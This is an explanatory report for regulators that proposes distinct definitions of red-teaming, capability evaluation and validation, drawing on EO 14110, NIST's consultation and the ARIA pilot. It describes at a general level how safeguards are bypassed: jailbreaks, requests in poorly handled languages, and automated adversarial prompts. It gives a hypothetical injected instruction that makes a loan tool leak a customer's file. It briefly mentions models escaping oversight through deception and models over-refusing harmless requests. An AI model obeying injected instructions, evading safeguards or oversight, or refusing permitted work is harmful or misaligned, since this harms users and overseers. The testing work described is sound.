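# Red-teaming, model validation and other kinds of AI safety test: definitions that regulators can write into requirements

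## Dual-use foundation models and the order to test them

AI safety testing examines an AI model, or a product built on one, for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Names for it include red-teaming, evaluation, vulnerability assessment and validation, and practitioners disagree on what each one covers. The disagreement matters little inside a laboratory, where colleagues can ask each other what they mean, but it matters more in a law or an official guideline. A company that must "red-team" its model before release will interpret the word in its own way, and the official who reads the results may have had another test in mind. The United States ran into this problem almost immediately with an executive order of October 2023 on a class of powerful models.

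### Models, systems and safeguards

A developer trains a foundation model on broad data, such as a large share of the text on the internet, and the developer or its customers can then adapt it to many tasks. The best-known foundation models are the large language models behind chatbots. Most of the training is self-supervised, meaning the model learns by predicting missing pieces of its data, such as the next word of a passage, so nobody has to label the data by hand. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how the model turns an input into an output.

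That trained network is the model. Customers use a system, which includes the model, its standing instructions, its filters, any tools it can call on (such as a search engine), and the screen the customer types into. Testing either one does not replace testing the other. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), a set of workshop findings from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of an app that exchanges data with a weather service or a search engine. The app can fail through those connections in ways that no test of the model alone would reveal.

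Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use or behaviour. Some are built into the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Others are added around it, such as filters that screen questions and answers, or checks on who may open an account. The protection they give depends on who controls the weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the filters and can often train away the refusals. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wrote that the safeguards on models with published weights "can be easily removed".

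Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do through better prompts, extra tools, further training or persistence. A model that fails a chemistry problem when asked once may solve it when a specialist breaks it into steps, so a poor result can reflect a weak model or inadequate testing. A threat model is a statement of who might cause harm, with what resources, by what route and to whom. The attacker might be a person with no scientific training and an ordinary chatbot account, or a foreign intelligence service that has stolen the model's weights. Only the first has to get past the safeguards, so a test designed with one attacker in mind reveals little about the other.

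### The definition in section 3(k)

President Joe Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a directive to federal agencies on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. In section 3(k) the drafters gave a name to the models that worried them most. A "dual-use foundation model" is an AI model that meets all of these conditions:

- its training data are broad;
- it generally uses self-supervision;
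- it contains at least tens of billions of parameters;
- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that carry a serious risk for security, for the country's economic security, or for the health or safety of the public.

The text gives three examples of such a risk. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many kinds of target. Or it might escape human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. A test for misuse, which is the concern in the first two examples, may well miss the third because it involves the model's own behavior.

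A model still meets the definition if its developer supplies it with technical safeguards meant to keep users away from the dangerous abilities. A chatbot's refusal to discuss nerve agents therefore does not take the underlying model out of the category. The phrase about easy modification extends the definition further, to what someone could make of the model with modest effort. For both reasons, testing the finished product with its filters on cannot settle whether a model falls under section 3(k).

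Training records show a model's parameter count and training data, but only a test can show how well the model performs a dangerous task, and a developer might want to know whether the rules apply before paying for that test. The White House avoided this problem by using the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The number of operations is easy to check, but it reflects the size of the training run and does not directly measure danger.

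The choice between "and" and "or" in such a definition affects how many models it covers. The Future of Life Institute read the order as using the broader "or", and urged NIST, the United States standards institute, to adopt that wording in place of a restrictive version that used "and". The definition also has a size condition, so under section 3(k) a model with a few billion parameters falls outside the category however well it performs at designing a pathogen.

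The fourth condition, the wide range of contexts, also makes these models hard to test. Most product tests start from a purpose. An engineer tests a brake for a vehicle of a certain weight, and a bank checks a credit-scoring model against the kind of borrower it lends to. A dual-use foundation model has no single purpose. The same model drafts letters, writes software and answers questions about chemistry, and customers will put it to uses its developer never considered. The developer also cannot cleanly separate good uses from bad ones, because a model that can find a software flaw for a programmer who wants to repair it can also find that flaw for a thief. Somebody therefore has to pick a use or a threat before the model can be tested, and the developer will make that choice if the requirement does not specify one.

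### What the order required, and what became of it

Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to produce guidelines that would enable developers, especially those of dual-use foundation models, to conduct "AI red-teaming tests". As a separate task with the same deadline, NIST had to produce guidance and benchmarks for "evaluating and auditing AI capabilities", especially those that could cause harm in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Department of Energy had to build its own tools for evaluating nuclear, chemical, biological and other hazards.

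The order required any company developing a dual-use foundation model, or showing an intent to develop one, to keep the government informed about its training plans, the ownership of the model's weights and the security around them. It also had to report how the model performed in red-team testing based on NIST's guidance and what the company had done to meet safety objectives. Until that guidance existed, the company had to include the results of any red-team testing it had conducted on easier access to biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and the model's potential to replicate itself.

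These provisions do not fit together well. The order defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, but the reporting duty concerned a model. The duty's interim topics were largely about what a model can do, which is not obviously a matter of flaws, since a model that writes working exploits may be doing exactly what its training prepared it to do. The drafters also wrote of measures to "improve performance on these red-team tests", which suggests a test that produces a score, while the definition describes a search. A careful compliance officer could have defended at least two readings of the duty.

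NIST (2023) then requested comments on 21 December 2023, inviting replies of up to 25 pages by 2 February 2024. Its lists of topics include red-teaming in three places. The first is under "Model validation and verification", as one form of that activity. The second is among the ways of gathering human feedback, alongside randomised trials and A/B testing, in which different users see different versions of a product. The third is a separate section, where NIST asked how red-teaming could complement other evaluation techniques and whether to test a model, a system or a deployment. NIST was asking because it did not know, but the request can be read either way on whether red-teaming is a kind of validation.

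On 26 July 2024, the day the 270-day deadline expired, NIST published a first draft of guidance called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. On its progress page, NIST grouped the capability benchmarks, testing environments and red-teaming guidelines under one heading and listed the draft and a few other releases as its work on all three. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which lists it among several dozen entries. The revocation ended the reporting duty, but the question of wording remains because NIST's guidance and a federal order of June 2026 both address the testing of powerful models.

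### The same words for different tests

Security specialists noticed the mismatch first, because the term came from their field. To them, a red team imitates an attacker and tries to break into a company or a network. The day after Biden signed the executive order, Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* reported that in AI the term now covered any programme that lets users try a tool to see which prompts bring out bad answers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* notes that the official definition includes both security and non-security tests, so a search for stolen data and a search for discriminatory language are both called red-teaming.

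In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed the replies to NIST and found that many companies and civil society groups thought the order's use of "red-teaming" was vague and supplied further definitions of their own. Google complained that people often use the term "as a catch-all" for AI safety testing, which it called confusing and potentially counter-productive. OpenAI, Mozilla and others wanted NIST to distinguish red-teaming models from red-teaming systems. OpenAI wanted this because it red-teams ChatGPT again when the product's interface changes, even if the underlying model stays the same.

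Other respondents defined red-teaming differently. HackerOne (2024), a security company, treated it as a security activity and warned against letting it replace vulnerability management, the routine work of tracking and repairing known weaknesses. CSET (2024) classified it by who does the testing, from a developer's own staff to a fully independent body, and proposed running it at four levels, including the model. GovAI's *Response to the RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the Executive Order*, a summary of comments from researchers at a centre for AI governance, presents model evaluations and red-teaming exercises as two practices. Gruetzemacher et al. (2024), in *NIST AI EO RFI Comments*, placed both in a single school of testing with roots in cybersecurity and treated "evals" as an umbrella term. None of these positions is unreasonable, but a single reporting duty cannot use "red-teaming"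 in all of these senses.

Practice was no more consistent. Feffer and colleagues also examined six exercises that their organisers had called red-teaming, on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Some relied on recruits who spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while according to two of the accounts, work ran for six or seven months before release. Some early efforts looked less like attacks than like open-ended exploration of what a model could do, which is closer to capability evaluation. CSET found at its workshop that the terms "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" were still often used interchangeably.

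A loose definition of red-teaming is defensible up to a point, because the practice is young and needs room to develop. Feffer and colleagues allow that red-teaming may be valuable as a big-tent idea, but regulators have less room for vagueness. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* warns that a testing requirement that treats red-teaming as a synonym for AI testing is likely to be "wide open for interpretation". This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith.

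Suppose a regulator requires a company to red-team its new model for biological-weapons risk before release and submit the results. The company gives forty testers, several of them biologists, two weeks with the chatbot it is about to sell, with refusals and filters switched on. They find nine ways to get a forbidden answer. Engineers close all nine, the testers try again and fail, and the company accurately reports that it has red-teamed the model and fixed every problem it found. But the regulator wanted to know whether the model would enable someone with no training to obtain a biological weapon if its refusals were removed and specialists pushed it as hard as they could. She takes the report to mean that it would not. If someone later steals the weights, or the company publishes them, the nine fixes may be useless, and nobody will have measured what the model can do without its safeguards.

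Both sides acted sincerely, from the different concerns that CSET describes: commercial developers may care chiefly about the safety of a product, and national-security bodies about harm on the scale of a society. What they lacked was a separate name for each test. Five names cover most of the activities that people have been calling red-teaming, evaluation or validation:

- **Red-teaming** is a search by testers who adapt their attempts to what they see, meant to show that a given failure can occur.
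- **Vulnerability assessment** is a systematic listing and ranking of the weaknesses in a defined system that an attacker could exploit.
- **Output-behaviour testing** runs a stated set of inputs and measures how often the outputs break a stated rule.
- **Capability evaluation** measures the most a model can do at a task when testers try hard to bring the ability out.
- **Model validation** checks, with evidence, that a model is fit for a stated use, and establishes where it is not.

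In these terms the company red-teamed its system, and the regulator needed a capability evaluation of the model.

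## Six questions that separate one kind of test from another

Two testers can spend an afternoon typing biology questions into the same chatbot and still carry out different tests. One works through a list she wrote the week before and counts the bad answers. The other rewrites each question in the light of the last reply until the chatbot slips. The five names are useful only if an outsider can tell from a description of the work which one applies, and six questions are usually enough for that:

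1. What does the tester examine: the model, a system built on it, or a deployment, meaning the system in use by particular people for a particular job?
2. Are the safeguards on, weakened or off?
3. Does the tester fix the inputs beforehand or adapt them during the test?
4. What claim should the result support: that a failure exists, how often it occurs, the most the model can do, or that the model is fit for a use?
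5. What standard will somebody judge the result by?
6. What must the report contain?

### One model sold as two products

An invented developer has trained one large language model and sells it as two products. One is a chatbot open to anyone who makes an account. The other is sold to a bank, whose software sends the model the documents in a loan file (the application, the account history, the letters) and shows a loan officer a one-page summary. The developer trained the model to refuse dangerous biology questions, such as how to make a virus spread more easily. It also added an output filter to both products that blocks answers containing dangerous biology. The model's weights stay on the developer's servers.

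The chatbot and the bank's tool use the same model weights, but a test of one reveals little about the other. Asking the chatbot about viruses doesn't show whether the bank's summaries leave out missed payments. A deployment also includes the people who use the software. If the summaries are usually right, loan officers may stop opening the files, and a test of the software alone would not show it. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, went further in its 2024 reply to NIST, arguing that testers should examine the system with every "affordance" that someone could realistically give it, such as web search or a larger and more varied set of users. On that view, a developer that could plausibly add a search tool later should test its model with one, even though neither product has one today.

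Each safeguard setting corresponds to a different person in the threat model. A member of the public would face every safeguard, while a thief with a copy of the weights would face none. Switching off only the filter shows whether the model's refusals still work without it. Apollo Research points out that testers who cannot get a version without safeguards have trouble telling whether a model lacks a capability or its safeguards worked. Safeguards can also block legitimate work. When a vaccine laboratory applies for a loan, the filter might block the summary of its file, a failure for the bank that a biosecurity test would not be designed to detect.

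A fixed list of inputs lets the developer ask next year's model the same questions and compare the answers. But the tester cannot follow up a promising answer, and if each question has only one wording, the results partly reflect that wording. Apollo Research warns that exact phrasing can have a surprisingly large effect, and recommends averaging over several prompts with similar meanings. Testers who adapt their questions can follow up any answer, but two testers given the same brief will soon be asking different questions.

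Most misreadings of test results are about which claim a result supports. Suppose a tester gets a dangerous biology answer out of the chatbot on her 300th attempt. She has shown that it can happen, but not that it happens once in 300 conversations, because each attempt built on the failures before it and ordinary customers do not work that way. If the developer replays 10,000 ordinary customer questions and finds no dangerous answer, that is decent evidence of a low rate among ordinary questions, but hardly any evidence about a determined attacker. Neither result shows how much biology the model knows, or whether the bank should use it.

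Someone also has to decide what counts as passing or failing. If a chatbot gives a textbook account of how viruses spread, a judge who fails it for discussing dangerous biology will rate the chatbot far worse than a judge who does not. A test of ability needs a baseline, such as what a biology student can do with a search engine. The bank might instead require that every missed payment in the file appear in the summary.

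The report has to record the answers to the other five questions, because readers can't work them out afterwards. For example, what "We found no dangerous answers" means depends on whether the filter was on. Medicine has dealt with a similar problem. Apollo Research cites the EQUATOR network, which produces reporting guidelines for health research, and suggested that NIST write similar minimum reporting requirements for AI evaluations.

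The five kinds of test differ on each question:

| | Red-teaming | Vulnerability assessment | Output-behaviour testing | Capability evaluation | Model validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What is tested** | Usually a system; the bare model if an attacker could get the weights | A defined system, with its connections and access controls | A model or system in one fixed configuration | The model, with any tools the threat model allows | The system in its intended deployment |
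| **Safeguards** | On for claims about the product; weakened or off to study one layer | On, and part of what the tester examines | Normally on, as customers meet them | Off or weakened, so that refusals do not hide ability | On, as in the deployment |
| **Inputs** | Adapted during the test | A systematic checklist, then probes of what it turns up | Fixed beforehand | Tasks fixed; prompts and tools adapted to get the best performance | Mostly fixed, and drawn from the intended use |
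| **Claim** | This failure can occur | These weaknesses exist, in this order of seriousness | Outputs break the rule this often on these inputs | The most the model did under this much effort | The model is fit for this use, within these limits |
| **Standard** | A description of the failure, written in advance | A scale of severity | A written rule and a judge who applies it | A threshold or a human comparison | The requirements of the use |
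| **Report** | Each failure, the steps that reproduce it, the effort spent | Scope, ranked list, suggested repairs | Inputs, number of runs, judge, rate and margin of error | Tasks, tools, effort, best result | Use, evidence, known limits, what would require a new check |

Some kinds of test are hard to tell apart. Capability evaluators, like red-teamers, adapt their prompts, but they do so to get the model's best work on a task that somebody set in advance. The effort they put in limits what the result can prove. A red team may also report the share of its attacks that succeeded, which looks like the rate from an output-behaviour test even though nobody fixed the inputs. Validation differs from the other kinds because it can draw on all of them. Banking has its own official guidance on validating models. The bank might accept a measured error rate as part of its evidence and still need to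 know what its loan officers do with the summaries.

### Rival definitions

These are working definitions, since no agreed set exists. Six months before the executive order's deadline for guidance, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked NIST to set up a task force to write a list of key terms. More than two years later, NIST was still asking for input on the definitions and uses of testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV). That was the first request on NIST's list for *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for designing assessments that was open for comment until 6 October 2026.

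Apollo's definitions are among the clearest on offer. Apollo Research uses "evaluations", or "evals", for "the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems". The properties include capabilities (what a system can do), propensities (how likely it is to do it across different settings) and alignment (how far those tendencies match what people intend). Red-teaming and benchmarking are two distinct parts of evaluation:

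- **Red-teaming** actively searches for a specific capability while interacting with the system. It aims to show that the capability exists, and makes no claim about how likely it is to appear in typical use.
- **Benchmarking** aims to find how likely a system is to behave in a specific way on a certain range of inputs, typically as a guide to real use.

Auditing is wider than either, and takes in evaluations along with checks on a company's governance and legal compliance.

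The most useful part of the scheme is the split between existence and likelihood. It explains why the tester with her 300 attempts and the developer with its 10,000 customer questions can both be right, and why Apollo Research wants benchmarks paired with red-teaming when the potential harm is serious. The scheme is weaker on ability. Apollo's red-teamer searches for capabilities, so the term covers both the person trying to trick the finished chatbot and the person measuring what the unguarded model knows about viruses. Benchmarking has a similar problem, because Apollo defines it by the likelihood of a behaviour, yet its examples of capability benchmarks include MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. A high MMLU score is evidence of knowledge, and it would be strange to read it as an estimate of how the chatbot behaves with customers.

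Gruetzemacher and colleagues, whose team included researchers at Wichita State University and Cambridge, sorted the field by community. They described four schools of thought:

- The **TEVV school** comes from engineering and from metrology, the science of measurement. Its main aim is to certify systems, and NIST is the leading example.
- The **benchmark school** builds datasets and ranks models on them, often on public leaderboards.
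- The **"evals" school** stress-tests the newest models for dangerous abilities that nobody planned. It includes the large AI developers and outside testers.
- The **cognitive school** borrows from psychology. It tries to infer the underlying abilities that explain a model's performance, because nobody can list in advance every task that customers will set.

The two schemes define "evals" differently. Apollo uses it as the general term and counts benchmarking as a kind of eval. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat benchmarks as a separate school, and write that in practice "evals" refers to adversarial testing and red-teaming. They name Apollo as an example of the evals school. Suppose a law required the invented developer to carry out evals for biological risk, and the developer ran its model through a published set of multiple-choice biology questions. It would have done an eval under Apollo's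 definition, but under the other definition it would have run only a benchmark and not yet started the adversarial testing that lawmakers presumably wanted.

The term TEVV causes the same problem. In the four-school account, the evals school is furthest from traditional TEVV practice. But *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), an account of three public red-teaming exercises, calls AI red-teaming a discipline within TEVV. The four schools are a convincing description of who works with whom, but they were not meant to define a legal duty. Drafters do better to specify the object, the safeguards, the inputs and the claim, because those mean the same thing to people trained in any of the four schools.

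### Three tests of the same applications

NIST has tried out some definitions of its own in a pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, or ARIA. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven applications. There were three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, a chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away anything after a chosen episode. Meal Planner called for recipes that suited a person's diet or allergies, and Pathfinder for travel plans built on real places and distances. Every application had to go through three "testing levels", which NIST (2025) defines as follows:

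- **Model testing** evaluates an application's capabilities with a set of prompts written in advance.
- **Red teaming** evaluates whether the application keeps to its guardrails when human testers attack or stress it.
- **Field testing** evaluates what happens when people use the application in realistic settings.

Even here, the terms are used inconsistently. "Model testing" examined whole applications, and in the table's terms it is closer to output-behaviour testing, with a fixed list and a judge. NIST takes its definition of validation from an international standard, as confirmation by objective evidence that something meets the requirements for a specific intended use. The pilot instead treated validation as the degree to which the output met the requirements.

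The *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) sets different questions for each level of testing. Model testing checks whether the model and its safeguards perform as claimed. Red-teaming measures how many violations testers can produce and under what conditions, and field testing measures how often people meet helpful or harmful information in regular use. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses red-teaming to identify failures and field testing to find their extent, but it lists checking a system against its vendor's claims under "verification and validation". Reva Schwartz is the first author of both documents, so even specialists in these definitions have not settled on one name for that check.

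The model tests used short lists of prompts. For Meal Planner, NIST used eight, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with complications such as a nut allergy or a guest with coeliac disease. Pathfinder had five and TV Spoilers three. The red team was much more open. Any adult living in the United States could join the online exercise in September and October 2024, and 457 people enrolled, according to Kennedy and colleagues. The red-teamers were told to make the guardrails fail, and a questionnaire afterwards asked whether they had needed to adapt their strategy.

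A guardrail failed if the application either released forbidden information, such as the end of a series, or withheld information it was supposed to give. If withholding had not counted as a failure, a chatbot that refused every question would have received a perfect score.

The rule was harder to apply than to write. Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations across 508 dialogues. Before any calibration, they had to judge 741 times whether the application had violated a guardrail, and 111 times, about one in seven, they could not tell. Ordinary users who field-tested the TV application rated its risk of revealing spoilers at 0.0 out of 10, the lowest possible score, while annotators scored guardrail violations in the field sessions at 3.26. The testers may have missed some spoilers, or the annotators may have been counting information that the application wrongly withheld. If people disagree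 about whether a chatbot has revealed a TV spoiler, a regulator should expect more disagreement about whether an answer about viruses is dangerous.

NIST converted the judgements to a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk that the output is not valid or reliable. It published example scores for three applications, one in each scenario:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
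|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns that comparisons between the applications are not meaningful because each had a different task, so Meal Planner's 6.30 does not mean it is a worse product than Pathfinder. The scores are useful only for comparing different tests of the same application, which is what each row shows.

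Pathfinder had its lowest risk score on the scripted prompts and its highest under red-teaming, as most people would expect. Meal Planner had its highest on the scripted prompts and its lowest with ordinary users. So a developer cannot assume that red-teaming is the hardest test and that an application that passes it will pass the others. The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the red-teaming and field scores include the testers' own opinions and some extra questions. But the pattern is the same if we average only the five questions that annotators answered at every level, which gives about 0.7, 3.0 and 2.1 for Pathfinder, and 6.3, 3.4 and 2.8 for Meal Planner.

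It is less clear why Meal Planner did so badly on eight questions about a barbecue. In *Branching Out*, a paper on the scoring method, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) offer three possible reasons. Users may have missed faults that annotators caught, the application may cope badly with single automated prompts, or the prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals. Each has a different remedy, and the last would mean fixing the test rather than the application.

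The pilot was also small. Greenberg and colleagues count 51 red-teamers, 19 field testers and 196 annotated sessions for the same three applications. They note that Meal Planner's high scores come from small samples and that the method does not yet measure uncertainty. The pilot is good evidence that the choice of test can greatly change the result, but weak evidence of how large the difference usually is.

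The pilot's method of combining scores shows how much can depend on the standard. Each application's overall score was the worst of its three levels, so Meal Planner's was 6.30, its score from model testing. A plain average would have given about 4.2. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* quotes Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division concerned, as saying that a single number "is often insufficient" for systems this complex, and reports that ARIA is not a certification programme.

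Schwartz and colleagues used TV spoilers as a proxy for dangerous information that dual-use models could make easier to access, including information about biological materials. This lets researchers study how people extract guarded information without handling anything hazardous, which is sensible for developing a method of measurement. But the invented developer could not use such a score to show that its biology safeguards work, because its refusals and its filter target dangerous biology and might do nothing to block TV spoilers.

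## Red-teaming

### From war games to chatbots

The name comes from military exercises. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the United States government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth began teaching officers to challenge their own side's assumptions. Military red teams have therefore both acted as the enemy and found flaws in plans before anyone carried them out.

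The National Security Agency brought the method to computers in the 1980s, using independent evaluators who posed as attackers to find weaknesses in classified systems. A security red team today may look for flaws in a network, send staff fake emails to get their passwords, or try to walk into the building. The team often has a set objective. The exercise also tests whether the defenders, called the blue team, notice the attack and respond.

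The term "red-teaming" became popular in AI with a contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in August 2023. According to CSET, thousands of attendees signed up to test eight language models, and the challenges included getting a model to give a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number. Participants did this by typing prompts and didn't have to break into any system. Some experts thought this was closer to stress-testing software than to what security specialists call red-teaming.

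Majumdar and colleagues complain instead that AI companies have kept the attacks from red-teaming but dropped its criticism of plans. They want red teams to start work as soon as someone proposes a system, asking, for example, whether the problem needs AI at all. This is good advice for a company but would be hard to enforce as a legal duty. An official can check whether a prompt produces a forbidden answer, but has no comparable way to check whether a planning meeting was critical enough.

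### The definition in Executive Order 14110

Section 3(d) of President Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined "AI red-teaming" in two sentences. The first gives the term's meaning, and the second describes how people usually do red-teaming and what they might find.

| Words in the order | Force | Effect |
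|---|---|---|
| "structured testing effort" | Required | Rules out casual experiments, without explaining what counts as structure |
| "to find flaws and vulnerabilities" | Required | Makes it a search; a flaw need not involve an attacker |
| "in an AI system" | Required | Covers any software or hardware that runs even partly on AI |
| "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers" | Typical | Leaves room for tests on a live product, or by outsiders |
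| "most often performed by dedicated 'red teams' that adopt adversarial methods" | Typical | Permits an adversary without requiring one |
| "harmful or discriminatory outputs" | Example | Extends the term beyond security |
| "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" | Example | Takes in failures that nobody provoked |
| "limitations" | Example | Takes in things the system simply cannot do |
| "potential risks associated with the misuse of the system" | Example | Brings in dangerous abilities, even in a system that works as designed |

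None of these phrases requires an adversary, and "limitations" broadens the meaning of red-teaming the most. A chatbot that cannot add correctly has a limitation, so finding this with a carefully prepared arithmetic test would arguably count as red-teaming.

Experts have paraphrased the definition in opposite ways. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a white paper from a workshop, describes the order as defining a testing effort "using adversarial methods", although the order describes these methods only as typical. The working definition in Majumdar and colleagues keeps the structured testing but omits the adversarial element. Panellists at the workshop asked whether red-teaming had to be adversarial or could simply look for flaws.

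Security specialists define red-teaming much more narrowly. NIST's computer-security glossary defines a *red team* as a group of people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" on an organisation's security. The group aims to show what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders in an operational environment. This definition requires an adversary and a whole organisation as the target, so the page of sums would not qualify, and the DEF CON contest probably wouldn't either.

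The glossary entry is too narrow for a dual-use foundation model. Someone who persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a virus more dangerous has not breached any organisation's network, but this is one of the failures the order's drafters most wanted developers to look for.

### Security and non-security red-teaming

The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that works on the law and policy around security testing, wants to keep security testing distinct from non-security testing. Its reply to NIST emphasised this distinction, according to Mitchell's *Security group weighs in on testing, red-teaming aspects of NIST role* (2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Coalition Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile* summarises a later version of the argument, which is that people identify, validate, mitigate and disclose cybersecurity risks differently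 from problems such as bias or false statements.

The bank's loan tool from the earlier example shows why this might be so. An applicant could hide an instruction in a letter that makes the tool reveal another customer's file. A tester can prove that flaw with one example, engineers can fix it by restricting what the tool can open, and everyone involved should keep the flaw secret until it is fixed. If the tool instead writes harsher summaries about applicants with foreign names, one harsh summary proves little, so the tester needs many matched files. The repair may involve retraining the model, and keeping the flaw secret mainly protects the bank.

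The distinction also affects the testers' legal position. Soon after the order, Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra wrote for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy that American law has protections for good-faith security research, but that it was unclear whether these covered someone testing a chatbot for discrimination. That gap has since narrowed somewhat. Alger (2024) reported a US Copyright Office statement that common AI research techniques do not violate section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts the breaking of digital locks. But HackerOne (2025) told the government that the Justice Department's policy of not prosecuting good-faith security researchers still did not explicitly cover tests for toxic content and other non-security harms. HackerOne has a commercial interest in such testing, but the gap is a real risk for independent researchers. Geiger has also argued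 that laws need to cover non-security risks explicitly, according to an event summary by Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy.

CSET would prefer one shared definition that accounts for both security and safety, but it worried that a focus on prompts would crowd out other attacks, such as stealing the model or tampering with its training data. A law could address both points by using one term and naming security and safety as its two branches. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, are hard to assign to either branch. The person using one behaves like a hacker, but the result may be harmful text rather than a data breach. A duty to carry out "security red-teaming" might therefore not cover someone who uses a jailbreak to ask about viruses. A definition based on the method, a search by testers who adapt their attempts, covers both branches,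 and the requirement can then name the failure that the testers must look for.

### How an exercise runs

Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, which differed in who did the testing and how much the public learned. However, companies may do more than they disclose.

| Exercise | Testers | Rounds | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers | One | All 38,961 attacks |
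| Gopher (DeepMind) | Another language model | One | Some examples |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Specialists | Several | Some examples |
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | Specialists | Several | No specific examples |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | Specialists | One | No specific examples |
| Various models (DEF CON) | Conference attendees | One | No specific examples |

Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers on red-teaming and jailbreaking. The exercises and papers show how much each step of red-teaming can affect the findings.

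The organisers start with a threat model. The Claude 2 exercise had the specific aim of investigating risks to national security. More often, developers chose broad aims, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour, in the hope that testers would explore many different risks. But testers with limited time sometimes kept returning to one area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there, and risks that take more work to explore may have gone untested.

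Next, the organisers recruit a team. Specialists can explore a subject in depth, but the choice of specialists determines which subjects are tested. Crowdworkers are more varied but have less time and expertise. A language model can write attacks in bulk, but a second program then has to flag the bad replies, and that program is trained on existing datasets that contain only certain kinds of offensive content. The testers' languages also matter, because some of the papers describe getting past safeguards by making requests in languages that the models handle poorly. A team working only in English would miss this weakness.

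Most teams could only send messages to the model and read the replies, although some specialists also had access to a version without safeguards. Some of the research papers assume an attacker who can only type prompts, while others assume one who can tamper with the training data or has enough computing power to search automatically for strings of text that defeat the model's refusals.

Detailed instructions push testers towards problems the organisers already expected. Vague ones avoid that bias, but may lead to findings that have little to do with how people use the product. Hoda Heidari, one of Feffer's co-authors, told the Carnegie Mellon University workshop that instructions can have important framing and priming effects, so a report should include the instructions.

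The search can be manual or automated. In 20 of the 104 papers, people wrote the prompts and checked the replies. In another 42, they used AI to help with one or both jobs. In 14, a program kept altering a prompt until something went wrong, and in the remaining 28, researchers attacked a particular weak point, such as the way a model reads images. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best current practice mixes automated and manual attacks.

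Somebody then has to judge which outputs are failures. Feffer and colleagues separate "dissentive" risks, such as hate speech, where people disagree about what is harmful, from "consentive" risks, such as leaking private data, where they agree. Of the papers, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. The distinction is not always clear, since the consentive group includes writing insecure code, which a computer security teacher might legitimately request. For either group, describing the failure in writing before the search makes it harder for the organisers to decide afterwards that an embarrassing output was acceptable.

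Finally, engineers repair what they can and the testers try again. Replaying the old prompts shows only whether those prompts still work, so a useful retest includes new attempts, preferably by people who have not seen the repair. It also includes harmless requests, because repairs can make a model too cautious. Feffer and colleagues cite research in which safety measures led a model to refuse to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

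### Findings without a rate

A red team's main product is a set of findings that someone else can reproduce. Each finding needs to include the system version, the safeguards that were on, the full conversation, the output, and the judge's reason for counting it as a failure. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the record should also show how many times the tester tried the prompt and how often it caused the failure.

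Like the tester's 300 attempts on the chatbot, these findings do not give a failure rate for ordinary use. The 38,961 attacks on Claude 1 are a valuable collection, but the share that succeeded would depend on the crowdworkers as well as the model.

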